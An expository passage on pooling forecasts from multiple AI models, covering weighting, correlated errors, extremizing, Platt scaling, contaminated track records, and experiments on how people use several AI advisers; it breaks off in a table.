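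The denominator is the mean squared difference between the two errors, so it is positive whenever the models differ. B's best weight is therefore positive only when *r* is below *a*/*b*, the threshold given earlier. The table shows the best weights when A typically misses by 10 units and B by 15. Using A alone always gives a mean squared error of 100.

| Error correlation | Best weight on B | Squared error with best weights | Squared error with equal weights |
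|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 92 | 111 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 100 | 131 |
| 0.8 | −24% | 95 | 141 |

At a correlation of 0.4, weighting A and B equally makes the forecast worse than A alone, but giving B 20% of the weight makes it better than A alone. A small weight on B cancels some of A's error without adding much of B's.

At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on B is negative because the two models usually err in the same direction and B usually errs by more. If B's forecast is higher than A's, both are probably too high, so the best estimate is below A's forecast. A select crowd can't use B this way because it can only include B at equal weight or leave it out.

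### Why fitted weights can lose to equal ones

The manager doesn't know the true errors and correlations, so she has to estimate the weights from past forecasts. Some of what looks like skill in those forecasts is luck, and the fitted weights will partly reflect it. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and she fits weights that sum to one for *m* advisers, using *n* past questions. By standard regression theory, the expected squared error on a new question is the error with the ideal weights multiplied by:

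(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *m*)

With 15 advisers and 30 past questions, fitting the weights nearly doubles the squared error compared with using the ideal weights. With 160 past questions, it adds about 10%. Fitted weights beat equal weights only if the ideal weights would improve on equal ones by more than this added error.

If two models' errors are unrelated and typically 10 and 15 units, eight past questions are enough for fitted weights to do better than equal ones on average. If the typical errors are 10 and 11, fitted weights need about 112 questions. Unequal weights help less when the models are similar in accuracy, so errors in estimating the weights can more easily outweigh the gain.

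### AI teams, from the silicon crowd to unequal weights

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an early test with language models, in which Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) took the median forecast of twelve models without selecting the best ones or learning weights. On 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament, the median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. The models could not have learned the outcomes in training, because the events had not yet happened. But 31 questions are too few to rule out a substantial difference between the two crowds, and the study didn't test whether other ways of combining the models would have improved on the median.

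Aitchison and colleagues measured how much each model contributed to their best team of five forecasts. The team lost about 1.7 points without Grok 4, but only about 0.6 without the model they had trained for forecasting. It lost less than 0.1 when either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro was removed, because those two gave such similar forecasts.

They also tried finer weights. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, while shifting weight to the forecasting-trained model gained about 2.7 points. The best mixture of the three gave that model 56% of the weight, Gemini 26% and GPT-5 18%.

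The paper gives no confidence intervals. Aitchison and colleagues regard the order of the models' contributions as reliable and the exact sizes as approximate, but even the order could depend on a few of the 113 questions. If all five forecasts in a team gave the actual outcome a 10% chance, replacing one of them with a forecast of 85% would raise the team's forecast to 25%. That change on one question would add about 1.2 points to the average score, so two such questions would more than account for the 1.7 points attributed to Grok 4.

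### Can two weaker models match the strongest?

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They used 70 models' forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores predictions of future events once the outcomes are known. They formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models, and the models in each group had all answered more than 1,000 questions in common. In each group, they found the model with the best Brier score and checked whether any two weaker models could together match it. They fitted each pair's weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

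| Result | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which some pair matched or beat the strongest model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Pairs within 5% of the strongest model's score | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Pairs at least as good as both of their members | 95.7% | 65.7% |

The results by group make success look easier than it was. Equal weights produced at least one winning pair in half of the groups, but only about one pair in sixteen won. Each group had 70 pairs on average, so some were likely to do well partly by luck.

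Peng and colleagues identified the winning pairs from the test results. A user would have to choose a pair beforehand, which is like choosing the best single model but with more candidates, since 18 models make 153 possible pairs. With learned weights, 72% of the pairs tested did worse than the strongest model. However, Peng and colleagues also identified the strongest model from the test results, and a user might not have picked it either. A more realistic test would use the first half of the questions to choose both a pair and a single model, and the second half to compare them.

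Comparing learned and equal weights on the same pairs is less affected by hindsight. Learned weights gave a better Brier score for 949 of the 1,121 pairs (84.7%). This is consistent with low estimation error, because each pair needed only two weights and had at least 500 questions to fit them on.

Some of that gain came from correcting forecasts that were generally too high, a correction the strongest model didn't receive. The weights could do this because they didn't have to sum to one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, they were 0.53 and 0.13, so two forecasts of 60% became a combined forecast of 40%. When Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately, the best of them matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so recalibration alone doesn't explain the pairs' success.

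The clearest wins came in five groups where the strongest model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024, so the results are weaker evidence that pairs can beat current leading models. In the group that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, no pair with learned weights matched the strongest model.

Larger teams added little. At least one team of three matched or beat the strongest model in 12 of the 16 groups, compared with 11 for teams of two, four or five. A pair matched the strongest model at a lower total cost in only 2 groups, based on the price of the text sent to the models.

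### Fifteen models and contaminated records

Douven fitted weights to many more models with much less data. He asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market, and told them not to search the web. He fitted the weights on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and tested them on 94 that resolved later, after all the models' training data ended.

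One method was logistic regression, which fits a weight for each model and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The other was a small neural network, which can also learn more complicated combinations.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 later questions |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
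| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Both learned methods beat the average and every individual model, but only logistic regression beat answering 50% every time, and only slightly. A method could improve on the models' average just by making less confident forecasts, without learning anything about which models to trust.

There is some evidence that the weights did more than make every forecast less confident. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the models' average gave the higher probability to the one that happened 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Logistic regression did so 63.3% of the time, and making every forecast less confident can't change that figure. But logistic regression's forecast was closer to the outcome than the average was on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large improvements on some of them.

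Douven concludes that the method exploits differences between the models' errors instead of finding the best models. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48), but hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

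Douven also derived a simple formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts. It did nearly as well as logistic regression, scoring 0.243. This is only weak evidence that two models are enough, because Douven derived the formula from data that included 48 of the 94 test questions. The formula also can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, which tends to keep its score close to 0.25.

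The study's results on contamination matter to anyone who ranks models by their track records. A record is contaminated if a model could have learned the outcomes during training. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish this from a second kind of leakage, in which the material supplied with a question reveals later information. Either kind can make a model that had access to the answer look like a good forecaster.

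On Douven's first 208 questions, many of which resolved before the newer models' training ended, the average of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the average of ten larger ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Douven warns that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. But choosing a select crowd on questions that resolved before training ended would favour models whose training data included the outcomes, which doesn't help in forecasting future events. Douven fitted his own weights on the older questions, so they have the same problem.

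### Choosing members for the information they add

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a rule for choosing a fixed number of models to answer true-or-false questions. The most accurate models form the best group if their errors are independent and each is right more than half the time, but if errors are correlated, adding a less accurate model may help the group more than adding a more accurate one.

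Their rule starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the truth. They measure this reduction in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If "true" and "false" are equally likely, a model that is right 80% of the time in either case provides about 0.28 bits. A second model with the same accuracy and independent errors adds about 0.18 more, while an exact copy of the first adds nothing.

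Turkmen and colleagues tested the rule with 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false items made from medical exam questions. They used 80% of the items to choose the models and learn how to combine their answers, and tested on the rest. Combining five models chosen by the rule gave an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Ranking by accuracy put four OpenAI models first. The rule picked two of these, then Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were less accurate but came from other companies.

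The best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on about 16.9% of the items. The five most accurate models together did no better, and the team chosen by the rule beat GPT-5-chat by only about 0.6 percentage points. Another method, which penalised models for giving similar answers, did worse than the rule because it chose weak models too early. Its third choice, GPT-4.1-nano, was right only 66.8% of the time.

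A second test, on 10,000 general-knowledge items, showed that using too many models can hurt when data are limited. Six models chosen by the rule had an error rate of 14.1%, but all 13 together had 17.1%, worse than the roughly 15% of the best model alone. Turkmen and colleagues combined the models' answers by looking up how often each pattern of "true" and "false" had gone with a true statement in the training items. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 training items, so many patterns appeared rarely or never.

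## Extremizing: when an average should be made more confident

An average always falls between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer can lie outside that range. Suppose three advisers each say there is a 70% chance that a shop will sell more than 100 units, and anyone without evidence would say 50%. If all three read the same sales report, the right answer is 70%, because the second and third forecasts add no new evidence. If each adviser has independent evidence, their log-odds add up. A 70% chance has log-odds of about 0.847, so the total is about 2.54, which converts to a probability of about 93%.

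Forecasters call it extremizing when they move an averaged probability away from 50%, towards 0 or 1. The most common rule takes the average *p* and a number *a*:

extremized forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The rule multiplies the log-odds by *a*, so a forecast of 50% stays the same, and a value of *a* below 1 moves all other forecasts towards 50%.

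| Average forecast | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 69% | 77% |
| 70% | 60% | 84% | 93% |
| 90% | 75% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

People usually fit *a* to past questions with known outcomes, choosing the value that gives the lowest mean Brier score.

### How much the evidence overlaps

In the shop example, the right *a* is the number of separate bodies of evidence. If two advisers share a report and the third has different evidence, *a* is 2 and the answer is 84%. Partial overlap gives values in between. Suppose each of *n* equally good, well-calibrated advisers sees a signal about the outcome, and the noise in the signals follows a bell curve. If the noise in any two signals has correlation *r*, the best forecast multiplies the mean log-odds by:

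*a* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This has the same form as the effective number of advisers.

| Correlation of the noise | *a* for 3 advisers | Three forecasts of 70% become | *a* for 10 advisers | Ten forecasts of 70% become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 93% | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 86% | 3.57 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 78% | 1.82 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 73% | 1.22 | 74% |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers justify only slightly more confidence than three. Here *r* is the correlation between the noise in the advisers' evidence. The correlation between their errors on yes-or-no questions is high even when their clues are unrelated, so using it as *r* would make *a* too small.

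Uncertainty that no adviser can remove also limits *a*. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) model experts who learn about a default rate from past borrowers. Suppose every default rate is equally likely at first, and two experts each see two borrowers, all of whom defaulted. Each expert should put the chance that the next borrower defaults at 75%. If they saw four different borrowers between them, the combined forecast should be 83%, while adding log-odds would give 90%. The extra cases reveal more about the default rate, but even someone who knew that rate exactly could not be sure whether the next borrower would default. If the experts had one borrower in common, the combined forecast should be 80%.

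### Why averages tend to be too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, start from the fact that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90. Suppose three forecasters have log-odds that are 2 too high, right and 2 too low. Their forecasts are 98.5%, 90% and 55%, and the mean is only 81%. The median is still 90%, and averaging the log-odds also gives 90%.

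Baron and colleagues at first thought this squeeze was the whole explanation, but then found that extremizing also improved the median. They concluded that forecasters keep their probabilities closer to 50% because each knows they have only part of the evidence. In their model, this caution multiplies a forecaster's log-odds by a number *c* below 1, and setting *a* to 1/*c* undoes it. The caution is reasonable because it can make each forecaster well calibrated. But the group has more of the evidence than any one member, so its combined forecast can justifiably be more confident.

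Lichtendahl and colleagues credit Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with showing that a weighted average of probabilities is underconfident, so even an average of calibrated forecasts generally needs recalibrating. In the earlier example, two calibrated forecasters with unrelated clues each say either 70% or 30% about an event that happens half the time. When both say 70%, the event happens 84% of the time, so their average of 70% is underconfident. Across all questions, extremizing the average with *a* = 2 lowers its Brier score from 0.193 to 0.181.

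Averages of numerical estimates have the same problem. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that a weighted average doesn't combine the forecasters' information, and they propose moving the average further from the long-run mean. If a shop usually sells 100 units and two models with separate evidence both forecast 120, the best estimate may be above 120.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Averaging log-odds avoids the distortion caused by probabilities being limited to between 0% and 100%, so the result needs less extremizing. It doesn't correct for evidence that is spread across several advisers, since three forecasts of 70% still average to 70%.

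Averaging log-odds also lacks a guarantee that the plain mean has, which is that its Brier score is never worse than the average of the advisers' scores. Suppose two advisers say 50% and 99.9%, and the event doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.998, which average 0.62. The plain mean of the forecasts scores 0.56, but the mean of the log-odds scores 0.94 because the very confident adviser pulls the combined forecast up to 96.9%.

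Tests have found only small differences between the two methods. Baron and colleagues report that working in log-odds seemed to do slightly better in their tournament data. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran a search agent five times per question and found a small gain from averaging log-odds in one comparison, but no consistent advantage. Peng and colleagues combined weaker models in equally weighted pairs. With log-odds averaging, slightly more pairs came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score (33% against 31%), but slightly fewer matched or beat it (4.6% against 6.2%).

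Murphy points out that averaging log-odds helps when an AI agent's run fails. The system recorded each failed run as a forecast of 50%, which has log-odds of zero. If four runs produce forecasts of 95% and one fails, the plain mean falls to 86%, while the mean of the log-odds converts back to about 91%.

### What extremizing gained in a human tournament

In the first year of a tournament on international events, 1,973 people forecast questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Baron and colleagues used 80 questions with two possible outcomes. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise and pooled each half's forecasts. They then fitted one value of *a* for each method across all the questions.

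| Forecasters and method | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing reduced the mean forecast's Brier score by 21% for the more expert half and 29% for the less expert half. The medians needed less extremizing than the means, as would be expected if the limits of the probability scale push means toward the middle. The less expert half's mean forecast was slightly less accurate than the more expert half's before extremizing and slightly more accurate afterward. Baron and colleagues suggest that the experts needed less extremizing because they thought they already had more of the evidence and so moderated their forecasts less.

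These scores are somewhat optimistic because *a* was fitted and tested on the same questions. The fitted values are also less certain than they look. When Baron and colleagues left out one question at a time, the best *a* for the experts' mean varied with a standard deviation of only 0.05, but those fits shared nearly all their questions. The usual jackknife formula, which allows for this overlap, gives a standard error of about 0.5, so the best value for similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.4.

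In a companion paper, *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues extremized the mean log-odds of geopolitical forecasts and estimated that the best multiplier was between about 1.2 and 3.9. Both papers therefore support extremizing forecasts from this kind of human crowd, but neither gives a precise multiplier that would suit other groups.

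### When the starting point isn't 50%

The usual rule pushes forecasts away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction when an event is rare. Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 30% is a strong sign of rain. If two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%, their combined evidence raises the chance of rain from 10% to about 62%. The usual rule with *a* = 2 would instead lower their forecast to 16%.

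Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore define extremizing as moving away from the base rate, the forecast people would make from prior information alone. They explain that each expert's forecast already includes this information, so the combined forecast should include it only once. For two forecasters in Phoenix, this means adding their log-odds (−0.85 each) and subtracting the base rate's log-odds (−2.20) once, which gives log-odds of about 0.50, or a probability of 62%.

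Platt scaling, a standard method of recalibrating a model's probabilities, can make the same adjustment. It multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a slope *a*, adds a shift *b*, and converts the result back to a probability:

corrected log-odds = *a* × log-odds + *b*

For the two forecasters in Phoenix, a slope of 2 and a shift of 2.20 turn a shared forecast of 30% into 62% and leave 10% unchanged. People normally fit the slope and shift to past outcomes. A fitted shift can also correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low, which extremizing alone can't do.

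### Platt scaling in the AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs in which several AI agents search for news and make separate forecasts of the same event. The report proves that extremizing is a special case of Platt scaling. Dividing the top and bottom of the usual rule by *p*ᵃ gives:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵃ)

This formula multiplies the log-odds of *p* by *a*, so the rule is Platt scaling with a shift of zero. The same argument covers log-odds extremizing if *p* comes from averaging log-odds. Alur and colleagues present the connection to Platt scaling as new, but Baron and colleagues had already shown that their own rule multiplies the log-odds by *a*, and the connection follows easily from that.

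Alur and colleagues then compared several corrections on one set of ForecastBench questions, with ten forecasts per question. Their fixed corrections used a slope of √3 (about 1.73), from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden (2022). This slope turns 70% into 81%.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of ten forecasts, uncorrected | 0.1140 |
| Mean log-odds, extremized by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling with slope √3 | 0.1076 |
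| Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted on another benchmark | 0.1104 |

The fixed corrections improved the Brier score by about 5% to 6%. The score of 0.1076 is also reported for the complete system, which includes a supervisor agent that revises some forecasts, so Platt scaling may not explain all of the improvement. Fitting on a different benchmark produced about half the gain of fitting on the same one, which suggests the best correction depends on the questions.

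The best slope on these questions was 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster and 1.72 for human superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. With its fixed slope of √3, the AIA Forecaster still scored better than the superforecasters did with their best slope.

Murphy found less benefit with a newer model. On 400 ForecastBench questions, Platt scaling gave no clear overall gain for an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, it raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model saw the crowd's forecast and by 1.48 when it didn't. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a gain of 1.48 points would lower a Brier score of 0.09 to about 0.081.

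The method that Murphy describes may overstate any gain because it leaves out only one forecast at a time when fitting the correction, so forecasts about the same question for other dates can remain in the data. Murphy also notes that the model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, while forecasts of French temperatures were underconfident. A single slope would make one of these groups of forecasts worse. Giving each source its own shift raised the preliminary gains for Kimi K2.5 to 0.98 and 1.80 points.

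### Correcting one hedging model or a whole crowd

Alur and colleagues say extremizing is needed mainly because language models hedge, which they think is probably a result of training on human feedback. A model that hedges needs the correction even when it answers alone. The main argument for extremizing a crowd is different, since it applies even when every member is well calibrated.

Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time about which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. The table shows the correct probability of "yes" when both favour it, and the value of *a* that would produce that probability from their average.

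| What each adviser says | If their evidence is independent | If they share all their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (hedging) | 84%, *a* about 4 | 70%, *a* about 2 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 84%, *a* = 2 | 70%, *a* = 1 |
| 84% (overconfident) | 84%, *a* = 1 | 70%, *a* = 0.5 |

The corrections for the individual and for the crowd multiply, so a fitted *a* of 2 could mean that two calibrated advisers have separate evidence or that two hedging advisers have the same evidence. Fitting *a* first to each adviser's past forecasts and then to the average of the corrected forecasts distinguishes these cases. Any extremizing still needed at the second step comes from pooling.

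The AIA Forecaster comparison corrects only pooled forecasts, so its scores can't show the two effects separately. All ten forecasts also came from the same model, although each agent ran its own searches and could find different evidence.

Two examples in the report show why it is hard to identify hedging from a single forecast. OpenAI's o3 estimated from the age of a swimming record that it had more than a 99% chance of surviving a given week, but submitted 97%, partly to allow for unknown risks. That does look like hedging. o3 also forecast a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise within a month. The index did rise, but o3 had noted that it rises in about 61% of months. If that base rate was the best guide available, 60% was reasonable, and a slope of √3 would have pushed it to 67%.

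### When *a* below 1 fits best

Baron and colleagues mention that they later found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. An average can also be too confident when advisers share evidence. Suppose one adviser has read a news report and says 80%, while another has read the same report and a later correction, and says 60%. The average is 70%, but the best answer is 60%, because the second adviser knows everything the first one does.

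The clearest evidence from AI models comes from the weights that Peng and colleagues fitted to pairs of forecasts in log-odds. When both models give the same forecast, the sum of the two weights acts as *a*. For the best pair in each of the 16 groups, this sum ranged from 0.76 to 1.58, with a median of about 1.01, and it was below 1 in seven groups. In a second analysis that required at least 4,000 shared questions per group, the sum for the best pair was below 1 in all nine groups, ranging from 0.65 to 0.85. At 0.65, two forecasts of 70% combine to give 63%.

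These are much lower than the values for human crowds, but the comparison isn't exact. Two advisers have less evidence to combine than hundreds of people do. Peng and colleagues also chose the best pairs using test results, and many of the groups share models. Their log-odds method has no constant term to shift forecasts up or down, so a low sum of weights may partly correct forecasts that were generally too high. Still, the fitted weights don't support extremizing every pool of models.

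Douven's 15 models are an extreme case, because their average did worse on the later questions than answering 50% to everything, which is what *a* = 0 does.

Murphy found another reason for caution in an experiment that added up evidence from successive searches. A language model rated how typical each search result would be if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", and the system converted the ratings into log-odds. The most accurate version kept 35% of the total, and versions that ignored earlier evidence when rating new results kept as little as 5%. Adding dependent evidence at full strength counts some of it more than once. The ratings were also crude, and Murphy chose the percentages on the same 80 questions used for scoring. The result is evidence against adding log-odds as if every clue were new, but it doesn't show that an average should move towards 50%, because 35% of a sum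 can still be more than the average.

Murphy also tested a method that could pull pooled forecasts towards 50% when repeated runs disagreed. On ForecastBench, cross-validation selected no such adjustment. Whether to extremize or to set *a* below 1 therefore depends on the models and questions.

Pools can also be well calibrated without a separate correction. Peng and colleagues measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten ranges and comparing the average forecast in each range with how often the events happened. When they combined probabilities with fitted weights, 69% of pairs were at least as well calibrated as the group's most accurate model, compared with 28% when they averaged log-odds with equal weights.

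### What an extremized mistake costs

Suppose three advisers each give an event a 70% chance, and extremizing raises their average to 93%. If the event happens, the Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.005, a reduction of 0.085. If it doesn't, the penalty rises from 0.49 to 0.86, an increase of 0.37. The extremized forecast therefore does better on average only if such events happen more than about 81% of the time.

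When the advisers share all their evidence and are well calibrated, events they forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Extremizing the forecast to 93% then raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50%, even though the extremized forecast favours the right side most of the time. The logarithmic score penalizes the mistake more heavily still, with a penalty of 2.66 for a wrong forecast of 93%, compared with 1.20 for a wrong 70%.

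Language models often make the same mistakes, so this risk is greater for a pool of AI models than for a crowd of people with varied sources. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that models often pick up on similar features of their training data, and that forecasts that share information should usually be extremized less. Alur and colleagues warn that extremizing moves a forecast further from the truth if the forecast starts on the wrong side of 50%.

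One of Murphy's examples shows how this can happen. The question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Only one of five runs accounted for the site's use of fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. That run forecast 28%, while the mean of all five was 57%. The site didn't make the change in time. Extremizing with a slope of √3 would have raised the mean forecast from 57% to 62% and its Brier penalty from 0.32 to 0.38.

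Agreement can be a sign of shared evidence. Suppose a manager's three advisers always say either 70% or 30%, and she thinks it equally likely that they share all their evidence or have none in common. Advisers with the same evidence agree every time, while three with independent evidence all agree on only 37% of questions. When all three say 70%, the chance that they share their evidence therefore rises from 50% to 73%. Her best forecast is about 76%, equivalent to an *a* of about 1.4. This forecast is closer to the plain average of 70% than to the 93% that independent evidence would justify.

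## What people and organisations do with several AI advisers

Most experiments on AI advice give each participant one AI adviser, so they can't show what people do when several models answer the same question. Two experiments from 2026 gave participants more than one adviser. In both, participants gave their own answer first, as in most research on human advice.

### Panels of one, three and five advisers

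In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 adults through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. In the main study, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three questions: whether someone in the US earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see their partner again. They answered, read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and answered again.

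The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction by checking a series of facts about the case. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba used only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so all the advisers were equally accurate, at 70%. The advisers gave yes-or-no answers, which participants could count as votes but not average. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to several equally good advisers, but not whether they would pick an apparent expert over an average.

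Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, those with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time after advice, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, the median score was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no clear difference to predictions of reoffending, and five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from five advisers.

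A participant who always copied the same adviser would have scored 70%. The typical participant on the dating task scored lower, even with three advisers to consult. Following the majority of three independent advisers would have given 78.4%, but the advisers were decision trees all trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped and voting would have helped less.

### Unanimous and split panels

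Participants responded strongly to agreement. The table shows how often they changed their answer when a single adviser or most of a panel of three disagreed with them.

| Task and first answer | One adviser | Three, split 2–1 | Three, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, wrong | 59% | 46% | 90% |
| Income, right | 51% | 40% | 79% |
| Reoffending, wrong | 36% | 31% | 54% |
| Reoffending, right | 27% | 25% | 58% |
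| Dating, wrong | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| Dating, right | 44% | 35% | 68% |

Unanimous advice led people to correct more of their mistakes, but also to give up more correct answers. On the reoffending and dating tasks, they gave up correct answers about as often as wrong ones. They were evidently reacting to how many advisers disagreed with them and could barely tell good advice from bad. The figures for cases where all the advisers were wrong come from few questions per person, so small differences between them mean little.

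Tsuchiya and Baba describe this response to unanimity as overreliance, but anyone who follows advice that is usually right will sometimes abandon a correct answer. On questions where participants had disagreed with the panel, their final accuracy was 53% to 57% when the panel was unanimous and 47% to 51% when it was split, although only the difference on the income task was statistically significant. Whether participants relied too much on unanimous panels depends on how often those panels were wrong, which in turn depends on how correlated the advisers' errors were.

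People with five advisers also paid attention to the size of the majority. Depending on the task, those who disagreed with the majority switched 65% to 88% of the time when the vote was 5–0, 38% to 74% when it was 4–1, and 21% to 30% when it was 3–2. Advice improved accuracy on all three tasks after a 4–1 vote, but on none after a 3–2 vote.

It makes sense to give less weight to a narrow majority. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, opposing votes cancel, so a 3–2 vote is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a 3–2 majority is also right 70% of the time, while a 4–1 majority is right about 93% of the time. Someone who is right 64% of the time alone and disagrees with a 3–2 majority should still switch, but the majority's answer then has only a 57% chance of being right. The case for switching is weaker if the advisers' errors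 overlap at all.

Larger panels split more often, even when their advisers are accurate. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a user would see at least two votes on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but the user sees such a split on about 61% of them. With five advisers at 70% accuracy, the user sees one on 44%. Adding advisers can therefore make the majority more reliable while giving the user more conflicting advice. Tsuchiya and Baba think confusion over near-even splits explains why five advisers didn't help.

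On every task, their participants' confidence also rose when all three advisers agreed and fell when the advisers split. The table suggests that agreement affected decisions more than disagreement did, since a split panel moved people only a little less than a single adviser did. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a study of one AI system that assessed text and images separately. Showing people both assessments made them more likely to follow the system's advice when the two agreed, but had no effect on their decisions when the two disagreed, even though disagreement gave some indication of which advice was wrong.

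In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave panels of three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. These changes did not significantly affect accuracy or how much people relied on the advice.

### Two AI forecasts and one's own

People can average numerical forecasts. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants in a university course play city managers. The participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. The advice was labelled as coming from a company's AI system (the "enterprise AI"), a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but Liu and Sinchaisri had set all the numbers in advance.

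In two of the rounds, every participant saw both AI forecasts. A weighted average fitted to the 138 final answers from those rounds had weights of 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on the company's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. For example, if someone first forecast 400 and the two AI systems said 500 and 600, the predicted final answer would be 493.

These weights are close to an equal average of all three forecasts, but Liu and Sinchaisri fitted them to everyone's pooled answers, so we can't tell from them whether people averaged the forecasts or switched between them. To find out, we would need to count how many final forecasts in each round matched one source and how many fell between sources.

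One check suggests that the weights describe individual decisions poorly. When Liu and Sinchaisri used them to predict participants' answers in later rounds, the predictions were off by 30 units on average, while the participants' own error in those rounds was 25 units. People may have switched between sources, used very different weights from one another, or treated the later tasks differently.

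The weight on advice also depends on how it is measured. When participants saw only one source, the pooled method gave a weight of 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. When the weight was calculated for each round and averaged across participants, the figures were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively. The pooled method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast, and its figures are higher, so people probably moved a larger share of the way towards the advice in those rounds. The lower figures are still above the 0.2 to 0.3 usual in research on human advice. But the human expert received at least as much weight as the AI systems on the per-round measure, so exceeding the usual range doesn't show a special trust in AI.

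Another part of the experiment tested how much people gained from two forecasts that always fell on either side of the true answer. In these rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri made the company AI's forecast too low by the same amount that the personal AI's was too high, or the reverse. If the true answer was 500 and the personal AI forecast 540, the company's AI forecast 460. Averaging the two would have given exactly the right answer every time, but participants didn't know this.

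| Rounds with both AI forecasts | Average error of participants | Error from averaging the two AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
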